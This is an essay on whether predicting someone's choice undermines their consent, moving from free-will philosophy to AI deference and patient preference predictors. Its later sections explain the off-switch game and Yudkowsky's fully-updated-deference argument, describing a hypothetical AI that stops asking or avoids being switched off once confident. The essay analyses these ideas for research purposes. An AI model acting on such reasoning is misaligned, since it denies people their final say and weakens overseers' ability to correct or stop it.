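Mill observed in *A System of Logic* (1843) that we don't feel less free because close friends are certain how we will act, and that we may even resent their doubts. If Ruth's husband said he wasn't sure whether she would return a lost wallet, she would probably be hurt. Mill also distinguished causation from fatalism, the belief that something will happen whatever anyone does to prevent it. A person who can get no food will certainly die, but an antidote can save someone who has swallowed poison. Mill thought human actions are like the poisoning, because a motive has its effect only if no other cause counteracts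 it. So even if a forecast gives a 96 per cent chance that Ruth will agree, she might refuse if the surgeon told her something different.

Kant, who rejected this whole approach, nonetheless wrote in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that if we knew all of a man's motives and everything that could influence him, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that he is free. He dismissed as "a wretched subterfuge" the idea that an action is free because its causes lie inside the person. He compared such freedom to that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up. Kant argued that the past is no longer in anyone's power, so a being who existed only in time and whose actions all followed from the past could never be free.

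Kant's own solution was that causal laws govern people only as they appear in time, and that the same person, considered as a thing in itself outside time, is the author of the whole chain of appearances. This requires accepting a lot of metaphysics, and Kant conceded that this view is inexplicable. His position is still useful here because it shows that someone can think Hume's kind of freedom worthless without thinking that predictability takes freedom away.

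### Desires about desires

Most modern compatibilists think Hume's definition counts too many actions as free. An addict who takes a drug does what he wills, and so does someone who washes her hands forty times a day. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to explain what they lack. People have first-order desires, such as wanting the drug, and second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on. On Frankfurt's view, a person acts freely when she acts on the desire she wants to act on.

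Ruth wants to be rid of the pain and is afraid of the anaesthetic. She doesn't want her fear to decide the matter, and it doesn't, so she meets Frankfurt's condition. Carl, who is addicted to opioids, agrees to the same operation mainly because he will receive them afterwards, and he hates that this is his reason. The hospital model might give both patients the same 96 per cent chance of agreeing, but only Ruth acts on a desire she endorses.

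Critics ask why a second-order desire should have more authority than a first-order one, since Ruth might have picked up her contempt for fear from a bullying parent. Frankfurt later put more weight on whether a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly. His account still leaves open how the person came to identify with it, and opponents of compatibilism use this omission to argue against him.

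In 1969, Frankfurt published a thought experiment about a man who cannot do otherwise. Black wants Jones to make a certain decision but would rather not interfere. He watches for any sign that Jones is about to decide differently, and if he sees one, he can make Jones decide as he wishes. Jones makes the decision Black wanted, for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have decided otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there. If so, a person can be responsible for a decision without having been able to make a different one.

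John Danaher's explainer for the IEET, a technology think tank, describes two objections to the story of Black and Jones. The first is that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have started to decide differently and so triggered Black's device, and this explains why we hold him responsible. The second, one of the main objections, concerns Black's dependence on prediction. Black can rely on his sign only if it determines Jones's decision. Libertarians deny that free decisions are determined, so a story that assumes this won't persuade them. The American philosopher Derk Pereboom has tried to repair the story. In his version, a man is about to cheat on his taxes. He could decide against it only if he first gave moral reasons a certain amount of attention. Doing so would not settle his decision, but it would trigger the device. He never gives them that much attention, and he cheats.

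Suppose that Ruth's surgeon, like Black in Frankfurt's story, will secretly alter her brain if she seems about to refuse. She agrees for her own reasons, so he does nothing. She may be fully responsible for her decision, but something is wrong with the operation, because he would have gone ahead whatever she thought. On Renzo's account of consent, anyone who acts on a person's waiver must be sensitive to it, so the fault lies with the surgeon and not with Ruth's freedom. An ordinary surgeon isn't in Black's position just because he can predict her answer. If he is 96 per cent sure that she will agree but would cancel the operation if she refused, her refusal has as much force as it ever had.

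### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza accepted that responsibility doesn't require alternatives, and in 1998 they published a detailed account of what it does require. It depends on the process that actually produces a decision, which they call its mechanism. The mechanism has to be the person's own, which means roughly that she has come to see herself as answerable for what it leads her to do. It also has to be moderately responsive to reasons.

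The test for responsiveness keeps the mechanism the same and varies the reasons. Across a range of imagined situations, the person should recognise good reasons for acting differently, in a pattern an observer could understand. Fischer and Ravizza call this receptivity. She should also act on such a reason in at least one of those situations, which they call reactivity.

Conditional predictions can provide evidence about this if they vary the facts of the case instead of the wording of the question. Suppose the hospital model puts Ruth's chance of agreeing at 96 per cent given the actual risk of the operation, 30 per cent if 1 patient in 20 died, and 2 per cent if half of them did. For Tom, another patient, who signs whatever a doctor hands him, the figures are 96, 96 and 95 per cent. The prediction for the actual operation alone doesn't distinguish them. Ruth is predictable because she responds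 to reasons and has good reasons to agree, whereas Tom is predictable because he agrees regardless of the reasons. The testers who approved plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment behaved much like Tom.

So a highly predictable choice can be free or thoughtless, and a model may help to tell which it is. But forecasts of how one person would choose under different conditions are hard to check, and sensitivity to irrelevant conditions counts against her choice being free. If Ruth's answer changed with the order in which the surgeon mentioned the good and bad news, she would be responding to something that isn't a reason.

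Fischer and Ravizza's second requirement, reactivity to reasons, may be too easy to meet. Alfred Mele gives the example of a man so afraid of open spaces that he has stayed indoors for years and would go out only if his house were on fire. He would act on that one reason, which is enough to meet the requirement, but his staying in hardly seems free. A patient who refused every injection, and would accept one only to escape a fire, would raise the same doubt about competence. Consent therefore probably needs a higher standard than Fischer and Ravizza's, but a forecaster's success is irrelevant to how responsive to reasons a person must be.

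### The consequence argument

Incompatibilists think these accounts describe something worth having that falls short of freedom. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen published the best-known version of their argument in 1983, and its main idea is close to Kant's remark about the past. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. We have no say over either, so we have no say over their consequences, including our acts.

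To apply the argument to Ruth, let P be a complete description of the world at some moment before people existed, L the laws of nature, and R the statement that Ruth agrees to the operation. Let N(X) mean that X is true and nobody has ever had any choice about whether X is true.

1. If determinism is true, then it is necessary that if P and L are both true, R is true.
2. Nobody has a choice about what is necessary, so N(if P, then if L, then R).
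3. Nobody has a choice about the remote past, so N(P).
4. Therefore N(if L, then R).
5. Nobody has a choice about the laws, so N(L).
6. Therefore N(R), and Ruth had no choice about agreeing.

Steps 4 and 6 both infer N(Y) from N(X) and N(if X, then Y). In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to this rule. Suppose Ruth has a coin and doesn't toss it. She has no choice about the fact that it doesn't land heads, because tossing it would not have guaranteed heads. The same is true of tails. Van Inwagen's principles then imply that she has no choice about the fact that it lands neither heads nor tails. But she does, because she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument by giving N a stronger meaning.

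David Lewis disputed the argument. He agreed that nobody can break a law of nature, but he thought Ruth can still refuse. On his view, if she had refused, the past or the laws would have been slightly different beforehand, but she would not have caused that difference. Compatibilists tend to find this convincing, while incompatibilists reply that people don't have an ability if they could use it only given a different past or different laws.

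Even if van Inwagen's argument succeeds, it doesn't support the freedom argument, because none of its six steps involves a predictor. If determinism deprived Ruth of a choice, it also deprived her grandmother of one when she agreed to the same operation in 1950, when nobody had a model of her. Statistical prediction wouldn't make Ruth's consent any worse than the consent surgeons have always relied on. Anyone who uses incompatibilism to reject consent given to an AI would have to reject consent given to anybody, at least if the world is deterministic.

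### Professor Plum and his manipulators

Pereboom's argument is closer to the worry about AI because it involves people who know how to produce a decision. In each of its four cases, Professor Plum decides to kill a woman called White for his own advantage. The table's last column adds a parallel in which Ruth agrees to her operation.

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | A parallel for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
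| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which they know will set off strongly selfish reasoning and lead to the killing | A device makes her unusually trusting just before she decides |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life, with the intention that he would reason this way and kill White | Someone programmed her at birth to become a trusting adult who would agree |
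| 3 | His family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist | Her family trained her from infancy to trust doctors |
| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world | She had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world |

In every case Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions. He doesn't act on an irresistible urge, and acting selfishly is often in character for him. He endorses the desire he acts on, as Frankfurt requires. He also responds to reasons, since he would have spared White if he had expected severe enough consequences for himself.

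Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could make Plum responsible in one and not in the other. Case 2 only moves the intervention back in time, and Case 3 replaces the neuroscientists with a community. In Case 4 nobody intends the outcome, but Pereboom thinks that makes no difference, because Plum would be no more responsible if machines that formed by chance had the same effect on him. He concludes that the best explanation for the verdict in all four cases is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. If so, meeting the compatibilist conditions is not enough for responsibility.

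Compatibilists can reply in two ways. In a hard-line reply, they accept that the cases are alike and deny that Plum is clearly free of responsibility in any of them. Michael McKenna makes this reply in *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008), starting from Case 4 and working back to Case 1. Someone who hasn't made up her mind about free will should be unsure whether Plum is responsible in Case 4. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should also be unsure about Case 1, however strange it is. Pereboom answers that an undecided person should remain open to new considerations, and that Case 1 reveals a kind of causal control that is easy to overlook in everyday life. Which side one takes depends on which case one trusts more, and neither side has an obvious way to persuade the other.

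A soft-line reply finds a difference between the cases. Demetriou argues in *The Soft-line Solution* that Pereboom's first case is ambiguous. Either the neuroscientists bypass Plum's own agency, which would explain why he isn't responsible, or his own thinking still produces the decision, in which case it isn't obvious that he is excused. Buckareff goes further in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that direct manipulation replaces the usual causal process with one that runs through another agent's activity. On his view, Plum does not exercise intentional agency at all, whereas an ordinary person in a deterministic world does.

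Deery and Nahmias, in *Defeating manipulation arguments*, distinguish the cases by what best explains the action. On the theory of causation they use, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second, and a cause explains more when this connection holds across a wide range of circumstances. In Case 2, the neuroscientists' intention has this kind of connection to the killing, because they would have programmed Plum to spare White if they had wanted him to. In Case 4, some remote event before Plum's birth is also a cause, but changing it would alter his decision only haphazardly, so his own reasoning explains the killing better than anything outside him does. On this account, how well the model forecasts Ruth's answer is irrelevant, but it would matter a great deal if somebody's intention that she agree explained her yes better than her own reasons did.

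*Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* adds that the manipulators need a power determinism doesn't provide. To programme an infant so that he is certain to steal or kill decades later, they would have to know about every influence that might reach him in the meantime, including some so distant that light from them hasn't yet reached the manipulators. That is correct, but it may not help compatibilists much. A team whose victims did what it intended 99 times in 100 would be almost as disturbing, and it wouldn't need to know about every influence.

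The same paper reports that Pereboom and Mele, who both devised manipulation cases, agree that someone who predicts a decision without intervening doesn't threaten free will, or at least not in the way manipulation is supposed to. This agreement matters more for consent, because it means that the most influential argument from manipulation doesn't count against prediction alone.

The column about Ruth also suggests that consent and blame depend on different conditions. Her agreement in Case 1 is plainly invalid. In Case 3 most doctors would accept it without asking how she came to trust them, although some philosophers think that an oppressive upbringing can damage a person's autonomy. Perhaps nobody deserves blame unless they are the ultimate source of their character, but a surgeon who wants permission has the more modest concern of whether Ruth, with the character she now has, has made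 this decision.

### Consent without free will

Pereboom, a free-will sceptic, thinks people lack the free will they would need to deserve blame. In the volume by Fischer and colleagues, he calls his position hard incompatibilism because he doesn't think randomness would provide that free will either. If earlier events left open whether Ruth would agree, and chance then settled it, she would have no more control than if those events had determined her choice. Being less predictable in this way would not make her freer.

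Pereboom argues against what philosophers call basic desert. A person is responsible in this sense if she deserves blame or praise just because of what she did, apart from any good that blaming or praising her might do. A sceptic about basic desert can still care how people come to make their decisions. *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* describes his outlook as optimistic scepticism, since he thinks morality and a meaningful life are possible without basic desert.

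A sceptic therefore still has reasons to distinguish valid from invalid consent, and they don't depend on basic desert. An operation Ruth agrees to after a night's thought differs from the same operation performed on her under restraint, whether or not anyone ever deserves blame. People need to be able to rely on others not to touch their bodies or take their money without permission. They usually know better than strangers what they can put up with. They also care about running their own lives, and would still care if they became convinced that earlier causes had shaped every decision they made.

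It does depend on deliberation having a point. *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso, 2020) defends the view that someone can deliberate rationally while believing that determinism is true, even if she also believes that a manipulator has determined the outcome. The main objection is that a deliberator must regard her options as open. A common reply is that she only has to be uncertain which option she will take and believe that her deliberation will help settle it. Ruth meets both conditions during her night of thinking. The hospital's forecast doesn't affect either condition if nobody tells her about it, and if someone did, she could reasonably doubt it.

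Premise 3 of the freedom argument is hard to defend alongside premise 2, because none of the accounts discussed here gives "free" a single meaning that makes both true. Pereboom gives a serious argument that determined choices are not free in the sense that basic desert requires, but it is doubtful that consent needs that kind of freedom. Consent clearly does need choices that are free in the sense of being informed, uncoerced and responsive to reasons, but a choice can be all of these and still be easy to predict.

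Defenders of the view that predictability undermines consent could argue that consent requires a real ability to refuse, and that the consequence argument shows nobody has one in a deterministic world. That position is consistent, but it would invalidate every consent ever given in such a world, whether or not anyone had predicted it.

### What people think about perfect prediction

Some scientists have argued that a machine that reads decisions from the brain in advance would rule out free will as most people understand it. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014) tested this claim in three experiments in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, the companion chapter by Nahmias and Thompson, gives one scenario in full, with figures from university students in Georgia.

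A woman called Jill wears a lightweight cap containing a brain scanner for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict every decision she makes, with 100 per cent accuracy, before she is aware of making it. When she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, they predict that too. They cannot alter her brain activity. On election day they see that she is about to vote for Green as Governor, and she does.

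Of the 122 students whose answers counted, 91 per cent agreed that Jill voted of her own free will, and 90.2 per cent that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12.3 per cent thought people would lack free will if such technology existed. Eighty per cent thought the technology could exist one day, so the students didn't seem to be dismissing the story as fantasy. Those who saw a threat to free will tended to think the technology would show that people's beliefs, desires and reasons have no effect on what they do. The related paper found a similar pattern when the scenario stressed that the mind is physical, and again when mind readers replaced the scanner.

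Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that people were changing the story in their own minds. They gave a version of it to American adults online, and 94 per cent said that Jill's choice was free. Although the predictions in the story were never wrong, 69 per cent of these people said that Jill could still have voted for someone else after the brain activity that predicted her vote, and 84 per cent said that she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her decision. In a comparison story, the scientists altered Jill's brain to change her vote. Among those who denied that this vote was free, only 12 per cent said that she could still have voted for someone else, and 21 per cent said that she could have changed her mind.

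"Could have" is ambiguous, and some participants may have meant only that Jill would have voted differently if she had had different reasons. Rose and colleagues tried to rule this out in a later experiment about pressing a button with the left or right hand. They asked whether someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use the other hand. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 5.23 when the scientists only predicted the choice and 3.12 when they caused it. This is good evidence that many people had not accepted the premise of perfect prediction. Confusion may also be part of the explanation. In the voting experiment, 43 per cent of those who called Jill's choice free said she was aware of her choice when the brain activity occurred, which contradicts the story.

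The challenge is weaker for the predictions AI systems make. If people think a free choice must leave some chance of choosing otherwise, a forecast that is always right conflicts with their view, but a forecast of 96 per cent doesn't. Current digital twins are wrong often enough to allow for whatever chance the participants had in mind. However, none of these experiments asked about consent, and people may set different conditions for valid consent than for a free vote.

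The two teams' results agree on manipulation. In Rose and colleagues' first experiment, every participant who read that the scientists had altered Jill's brain denied that she had chosen freely. Nahmias and Thompson report that 80.2 per cent of 166 participants denied this in their version, which also included a vote that the scientists could have altered but did not. In that case, 74.3 per cent said that Jill voted of her own free will, compared with 91 per cent when the scientists could only predict her vote.

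## If an AI can predict the answer, does it still have to ask?

Suppose Ruth's surgeon is 96 per cent sure that she will agree to the operation, and that her yes would be free and valid. According to the redundancy argument, he may as well skip the question, because the only reason to ask is to find out the answer. A well-known mathematical model of AI deference makes the same assumption, and an AI in that model stops asking once it is confident enough. But someone can predict Ruth's answer correctly and still be wrong about what she wants, and even someone who knows what she wants may not have her permission. Medical ethicists have argued about these differences for years, because many patients can't answer.

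### What an answer is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an AI has a reason to let a person stop it. A robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to benefit this person, but it isn't sure that the action would. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing the person, so the game also applies to an assistant that moves someone's money without asking.

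Let U be the benefit of the action to the person, with U = 0 if nothing happens. A robot that doesn't ask will act only if it expects a benefit on average, so it achieves max(E[U], 0), where E means the average over everything it considers possible. If it asks, and she knows whether the action would help her, she allows it only when U is positive. The value of asking is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

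This is never negative, because a person who knows her own interests only ever blocks actions that would have hurt her.

Suppose moving Ana's savings is worth +10 to her if the deposit suits her and −8 if it doesn't, because she will need the money and have to pay the penalty. At 60 per cent confidence that it suits her, moving the money without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the AI asks first, she would stop a bad move, so the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking therefore adds 3.2. At 95 per cent confidence it adds only 0.4, and at certainty it adds nothing.

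| Confidence that the deposit suits Ana | Move the money without asking | Ask first | Value of asking | Value of asking if she sometimes answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.26 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 0.4 | −0.16 |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.08 | −0.43 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.50 |

In every row of the table, asking a well-informed Ana is worth 8(1 − p), where p is the assistant's confidence. Even a small penalty for interrupting her is therefore enough to make the assistant stop deferring. If the penalty is 0.1, the assistant does better by not asking once it is more than 98.75 per cent confident.

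In the last column, Ana says yes 95 times in 100 when the deposit suits her and 20 times in 100 when it doesn't. Asking now has a second drawback, because she sometimes turns down a good deposit. When the assistant is more than about 93 per cent confident that the deposit suits her, it serves her better by not asking, even if the question is no trouble. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain of U has a reason to bypass the person if she ever makes mistakes. They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

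They also work out the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

value of asking = σ²s − |μ|c.

The term s measures how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with its benefit to her, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her answer doesn't depend on U, as with Tom, who signs whatever a doctor hands him, s is zero and asking can't help.

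Designers could try to preserve an AI's deference by making it less confident than its evidence warrants. But then it asks too often and gets less done, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since an overconfident robot bypasses people who make mistakes, while one that is too unsure is no use to them.

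### Fully updated deference

In the game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the robot had other sources of information, it might do better to disable its off switch, learn what she wants from those sources, and then decide for itself. A model that predicts Ana's answers from her messages is one such source.

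The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made this objection central to a broader argument he called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply from Yudkowsky's institute to the research group of Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the off-switch game. In the argument, an AI knows that its goal is one of several candidates and treats people's behaviour as evidence of which. When they reach for the off switch, it infers that it has been pursuing the wrong goal, so it lets them. But it could do better still by studying people until it has learned all it can from their behaviour. After that, it has no further reason to defer, because it learns nothing new from their refusal. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off before it has finished learning.

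If the AI settles on the right goal, people lose little by this, at least as the game measures loss. The danger is that it becomes certain of a wrong goal, perhaps because its designers left the right one off the list of possible goals. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would have a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but not whether they want paperclips.

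Designing the AI to believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people wouldn't solve the problem. It let people switch it off only because it treated their behaviour as evidence about that goal, so if it thought it could learn nothing from their behaviour, it would have no reason to defer when they reached for the switch. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out a design that avoids this problem, but it does show that an AI which treats consent purely as evidence defers only while it has something to learn, and may stop deferring when people most need to correct it.

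### The same behaviour, the opposite goal

The assistant in the game needs to be confident about U, which is whether the deposit is good for Ana by her own standards. A predictive model gives it confidence only about what she will do or say. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the same behavior can fit very different preferences.

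They describe a person as a goal R together with a planner p, their term for whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including all of her biases. Her behaviour is then p(R). They assume that the AI already predicts this behaviour perfectly in every situation, so further observation has nothing to add. Any goal at all is still possible, because for each one there is some planner that would turn it into exactly this behaviour. Ana's idle savings, for example, fit all of these descriptions:

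| What Ana wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Money she can reach at once | Sensibly |
| The best return | Badly, because she puts off anything that involves forms |
| Nothing in particular | By habit, which would be the same whatever she wanted |
| As little ready money as possible | Perversely, by always doing what serves her goal worst |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Let −p be the planner that treats every goal as p would treat its opposite. Then −p applied to −R produces the same behaviour as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. The last row is therefore almost exactly as simple as the first. The third row is simpler than any realistic account of Ana, because it only describes what she does.

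Yet people work out one another's goals every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what people tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that no amount of observed behaviour can supply them. A language model has probably picked up many of them from human writing, so it may judge Ana's goals about as sensibly as a friend would. But its accurate forecasts don't show that this judgement is right, because a model with the opposite view of her goals could forecast just as accurately.

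Larger data sets don't fix this, because biases from unrepresentative samples or missing variables don't shrink as data sets grow (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025, *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*).

This result also limits what the assistant can learn by asking. Ana's answer is behaviour too, and it reveals her goal only if she mostly means what she says. That assumption can apply equally to an answer she gives and to one the assistant correctly predicts she would give. So Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives the assistant a reason to be less confident than its forecasts suggest, which makes asking more valuable in the off-switch game. It doesn't show that asking would be necessary if the assistant knew what she wants.

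Even an AI that knows Ana's preferences exactly may lack some fact that she has, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. For example, if she made an offer on a flat over the phone this morning, she needs her 20,000 euros next month, and the assistant can find this out most quickly by asking her.

### Consent that nobody gave

If the assistant knows that Ana would say yes, does that give it permission? Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would give if asked. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, begins with cases in which such consent seems to matter. Doctors give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion she needs because she would surely agree to it. You hold back a stranger who is walking towards an unsafe bridge and doesn't speak your language, because he would thank you if he understood.

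One objection is that consent is a power, and a power has an effect only when someone uses it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same point in the 1970s when he argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. He was responding to John Rawls, who defended principles of justice as the ones people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin's objection also applies to proposals to govern AI by principles people would agree to.

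A different objection is that hypothetical consent does no work even where it seems to. Enoch sets this out in steps, which for the transfusion are:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent to it.
2. She would consent because she wants to live and cares about people and projects she could return to.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
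4. Therefore, the transfusion is permissible because she wants to live and has these attachments.
5. Therefore, her hypothetical consent does nothing to justify it.

On this view, a prediction of what she would say is at most a clue to the reasons that matter. Together, the two objections make it hard to see what hypothetical consent adds. It doesn't engage a person's will, if that is why consent matters, and if consent matters because it tracks her reasons, then any justification comes from those reasons.

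Enoch answers that autonomy covers two concerns. Sovereignty means having the final say over one's own affairs, and what he calls nonalienation means living in line with one's central commitments. He argues that hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but never sovereignty. A transfusion would save the life of an unconscious Jehovah's Witness, but if she would have refused it because of her faith, giving it to her conflicts with something central to her life. Arguably, what matters here is her faith rather than the refusal inferred from it. Her doctors would still need to know about her faith, and asking what she would have said is a good way to find out.

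Ana's case is different because she can have the final say. If the assistant moves her money based on a correct prediction, the result may fit her commitments perfectly, but she has not made the decision.

### Choosing for oneself

Other reasons to want a choice have little to do with rights. In 1988 and again in 1998, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished three. Choosing has instrumental value when the chooser is the best judge of what will suit her, as a diner usually is when ordering a meal. It has representative value when she wants the result to express her own taste or feelings. Scanlon wanted to choose his own living room furniture for this reason, even though a decorator might do it better. It has symbolic value when being allowed to choose marks someone as a competent adult.

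Better prediction reduces only the instrumental value of letting people choose. If an AI could foresee exactly which words Ana would write for her sister's wedding, and wrote them for her, the speech would be the same but it wouldn't be hers. If a bank's assistant asked all its customers except those over 75 before moving their savings, the older customers could reasonably feel insulted, even if it predicted their answers perfectly.

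Some of this can be added to the off-switch game. If having the choice is worth v to Ana, the value of asking her becomes 8(1 − p) + v, which is still v when the assistant is certain (p = 1). If v is 0.5 and an interruption subtracts 0.1, the assistant would ask her every time. But v varies a great deal between decisions. Ana may care about deciding where her savings go and not at all about which day her phone bill is paid, and for many small decisions being asked is only a nuisance.

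The assistant would still weigh the benefit of asking against the downsides. If the interest rate were about to drop and waiting for Ana would leave her 2 worse off, a confident assistant would go ahead without her. If the assistant needed her permission to act, it would have to wait however confident it was. Designers who want the assistant to respect Ana's final say therefore have to require her permission instead of just giving her answer a high value.

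### Predicting for patients who cannot answer

Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient what treatment they want. When adults have capacity, their own wishes guide their treatment, as *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains, but when they lose it, a surrogate, often a relative, usually decides for them. In many countries the surrogate has to follow the standard of substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. This requires a prediction, and a 2006 systematic review found that relatives got it wrong in about a third of cases.

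In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably have wanted.

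The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected that this treats a person's preferences as if her demographic group fixed them. He compared it to a legal puzzle about evidence, in which a blue bus runs a man over and one company owns 99 per cent of the blue buses in town. Many legal scholars think this isn't enough to hold the company liable, however high the probability. The philosopher Stephen John objected that the predictor might rely on facts the patient wouldn't count as reasons. A devout Catholic might want her religion, but not her age, to influence her treatment, while the model would use both.

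E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler answered these objections in 2022. Being born in the American Midwest may be evidence that someone would refuse aggressive treatment at the end of life, even if it neither caused the refusal nor is a reason for it. They also think the bus puzzle is a poor comparison. A court starts by presuming that the company isn't liable, whereas doctors would use the predictor when it is unclear both what the patient wanted and what is medically best, so they have no presumption to overcome.

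Jardas and colleagues test John's objection by imagining an unconscious woman who was ashamed of her birthplace and didn't want anyone to consider it. The predictor has a 75 per cent chance of identifying the treatment she would want if it uses her birthplace, and a 55 per cent chance if it doesn't. They accept that using it would go against her wishes, but think it would serve her autonomy, because the treatment becomes part of her life and the surrogate's reasons for choosing it do not. But a person can care as much about how others decide for her as about what they decide, and if she said so clearly while she was competent, it seems odd to override her in the name of her autonomy.

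Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds their defence convincing against the earlier objections but raises a new one, based on people's preferences about their own preferences. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, a patient might have a preference she does not want to act on. A model might correctly predict what she would choose but not whether she would want that preference to decide the matter.

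Most patients don't seem to share the critics' discomfort. In the largest survey that Jardas and colleagues cite, nearly 80 per cent wanted doctors or families to use a predictor if it improved accuracy, and 15 per cent didn't want anyone to use it. But only 7 per cent wanted its prediction to prevail over their family's objections, while 54 per cent wanted their families to receive the prediction and then decide.

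### A model of one patient

In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, a language model further trained on one patient's own emails, medical records, interviews or questionnaires. This answers Sharadin's objection about demographic groups, since the evidence would come from the patient herself. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to later critics of the proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The model's output could also include its evidence, such as a 1990 email in which a patient told a friend that he would never want to live as the friend's father did after a stroke. Relatives could then judge how much weight to give that email.

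Some critics argue that if a patient's messages contain a clear statement like that one, her family can read it without a model, and if they don't, the model is only guessing. But a preference can also be scattered across thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. The critics' argument still suggests that a search tool would provide a good part of the benefit.

Earp and colleagues also say that the model should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, which may not be the one the patient would have chosen. Their example is a man who would have refused an injection because of a morbid fear of needles. They don't think doctors should withhold intravenous drugs from him for that reason once he is unconscious. The model is therefore meant to go against the answer a patient would have given when that answer conflicts with the patient's deeper values.

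### How accurate are the predictors?

Earp and colleagues report that two early critics of the personalised predictor, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, have since built something like it. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes their three models, trained on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One used demographic facts, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and the third used richer information about each person's preferences. The models predicted whether people would want doctors to try to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Their accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, and all three did better than the participants' own partners.

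A general-purpose language model has achieved similar accuracy on a different task. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, now an old model, could predict choices between two cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. They used 50 synthetic patients based on real patients' answers. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. In a separate test, its accuracy was 53 per cent with five examples, little better than chance, and 64 per cent with ten. Adding more examples after that made little difference.

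*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore's medical school, gives a higher figure of 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype. That is encouraging, but an agreement rate means little without knowing how often a simple guess would agree. Earp and colleagues hope for accuracy of about 85 per cent, citing the interview-based digital twins of Park and colleagues. But the twins matched only about 68 per cent of people's actual answers, and the 85 per cent score is relative to how consistently people matched their own answers.

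Predictors thus seem to do about as well as relatives or somewhat better. This is a good reason to show relatives the predictions, but a poor reason not to ask people who can answer for themselves. If the AI in the off-switch game is 70 per cent confident and the stakes are the same as before, asking a well-informed person is worth 2.4, nearly a quarter of the benefit of getting the decision right.

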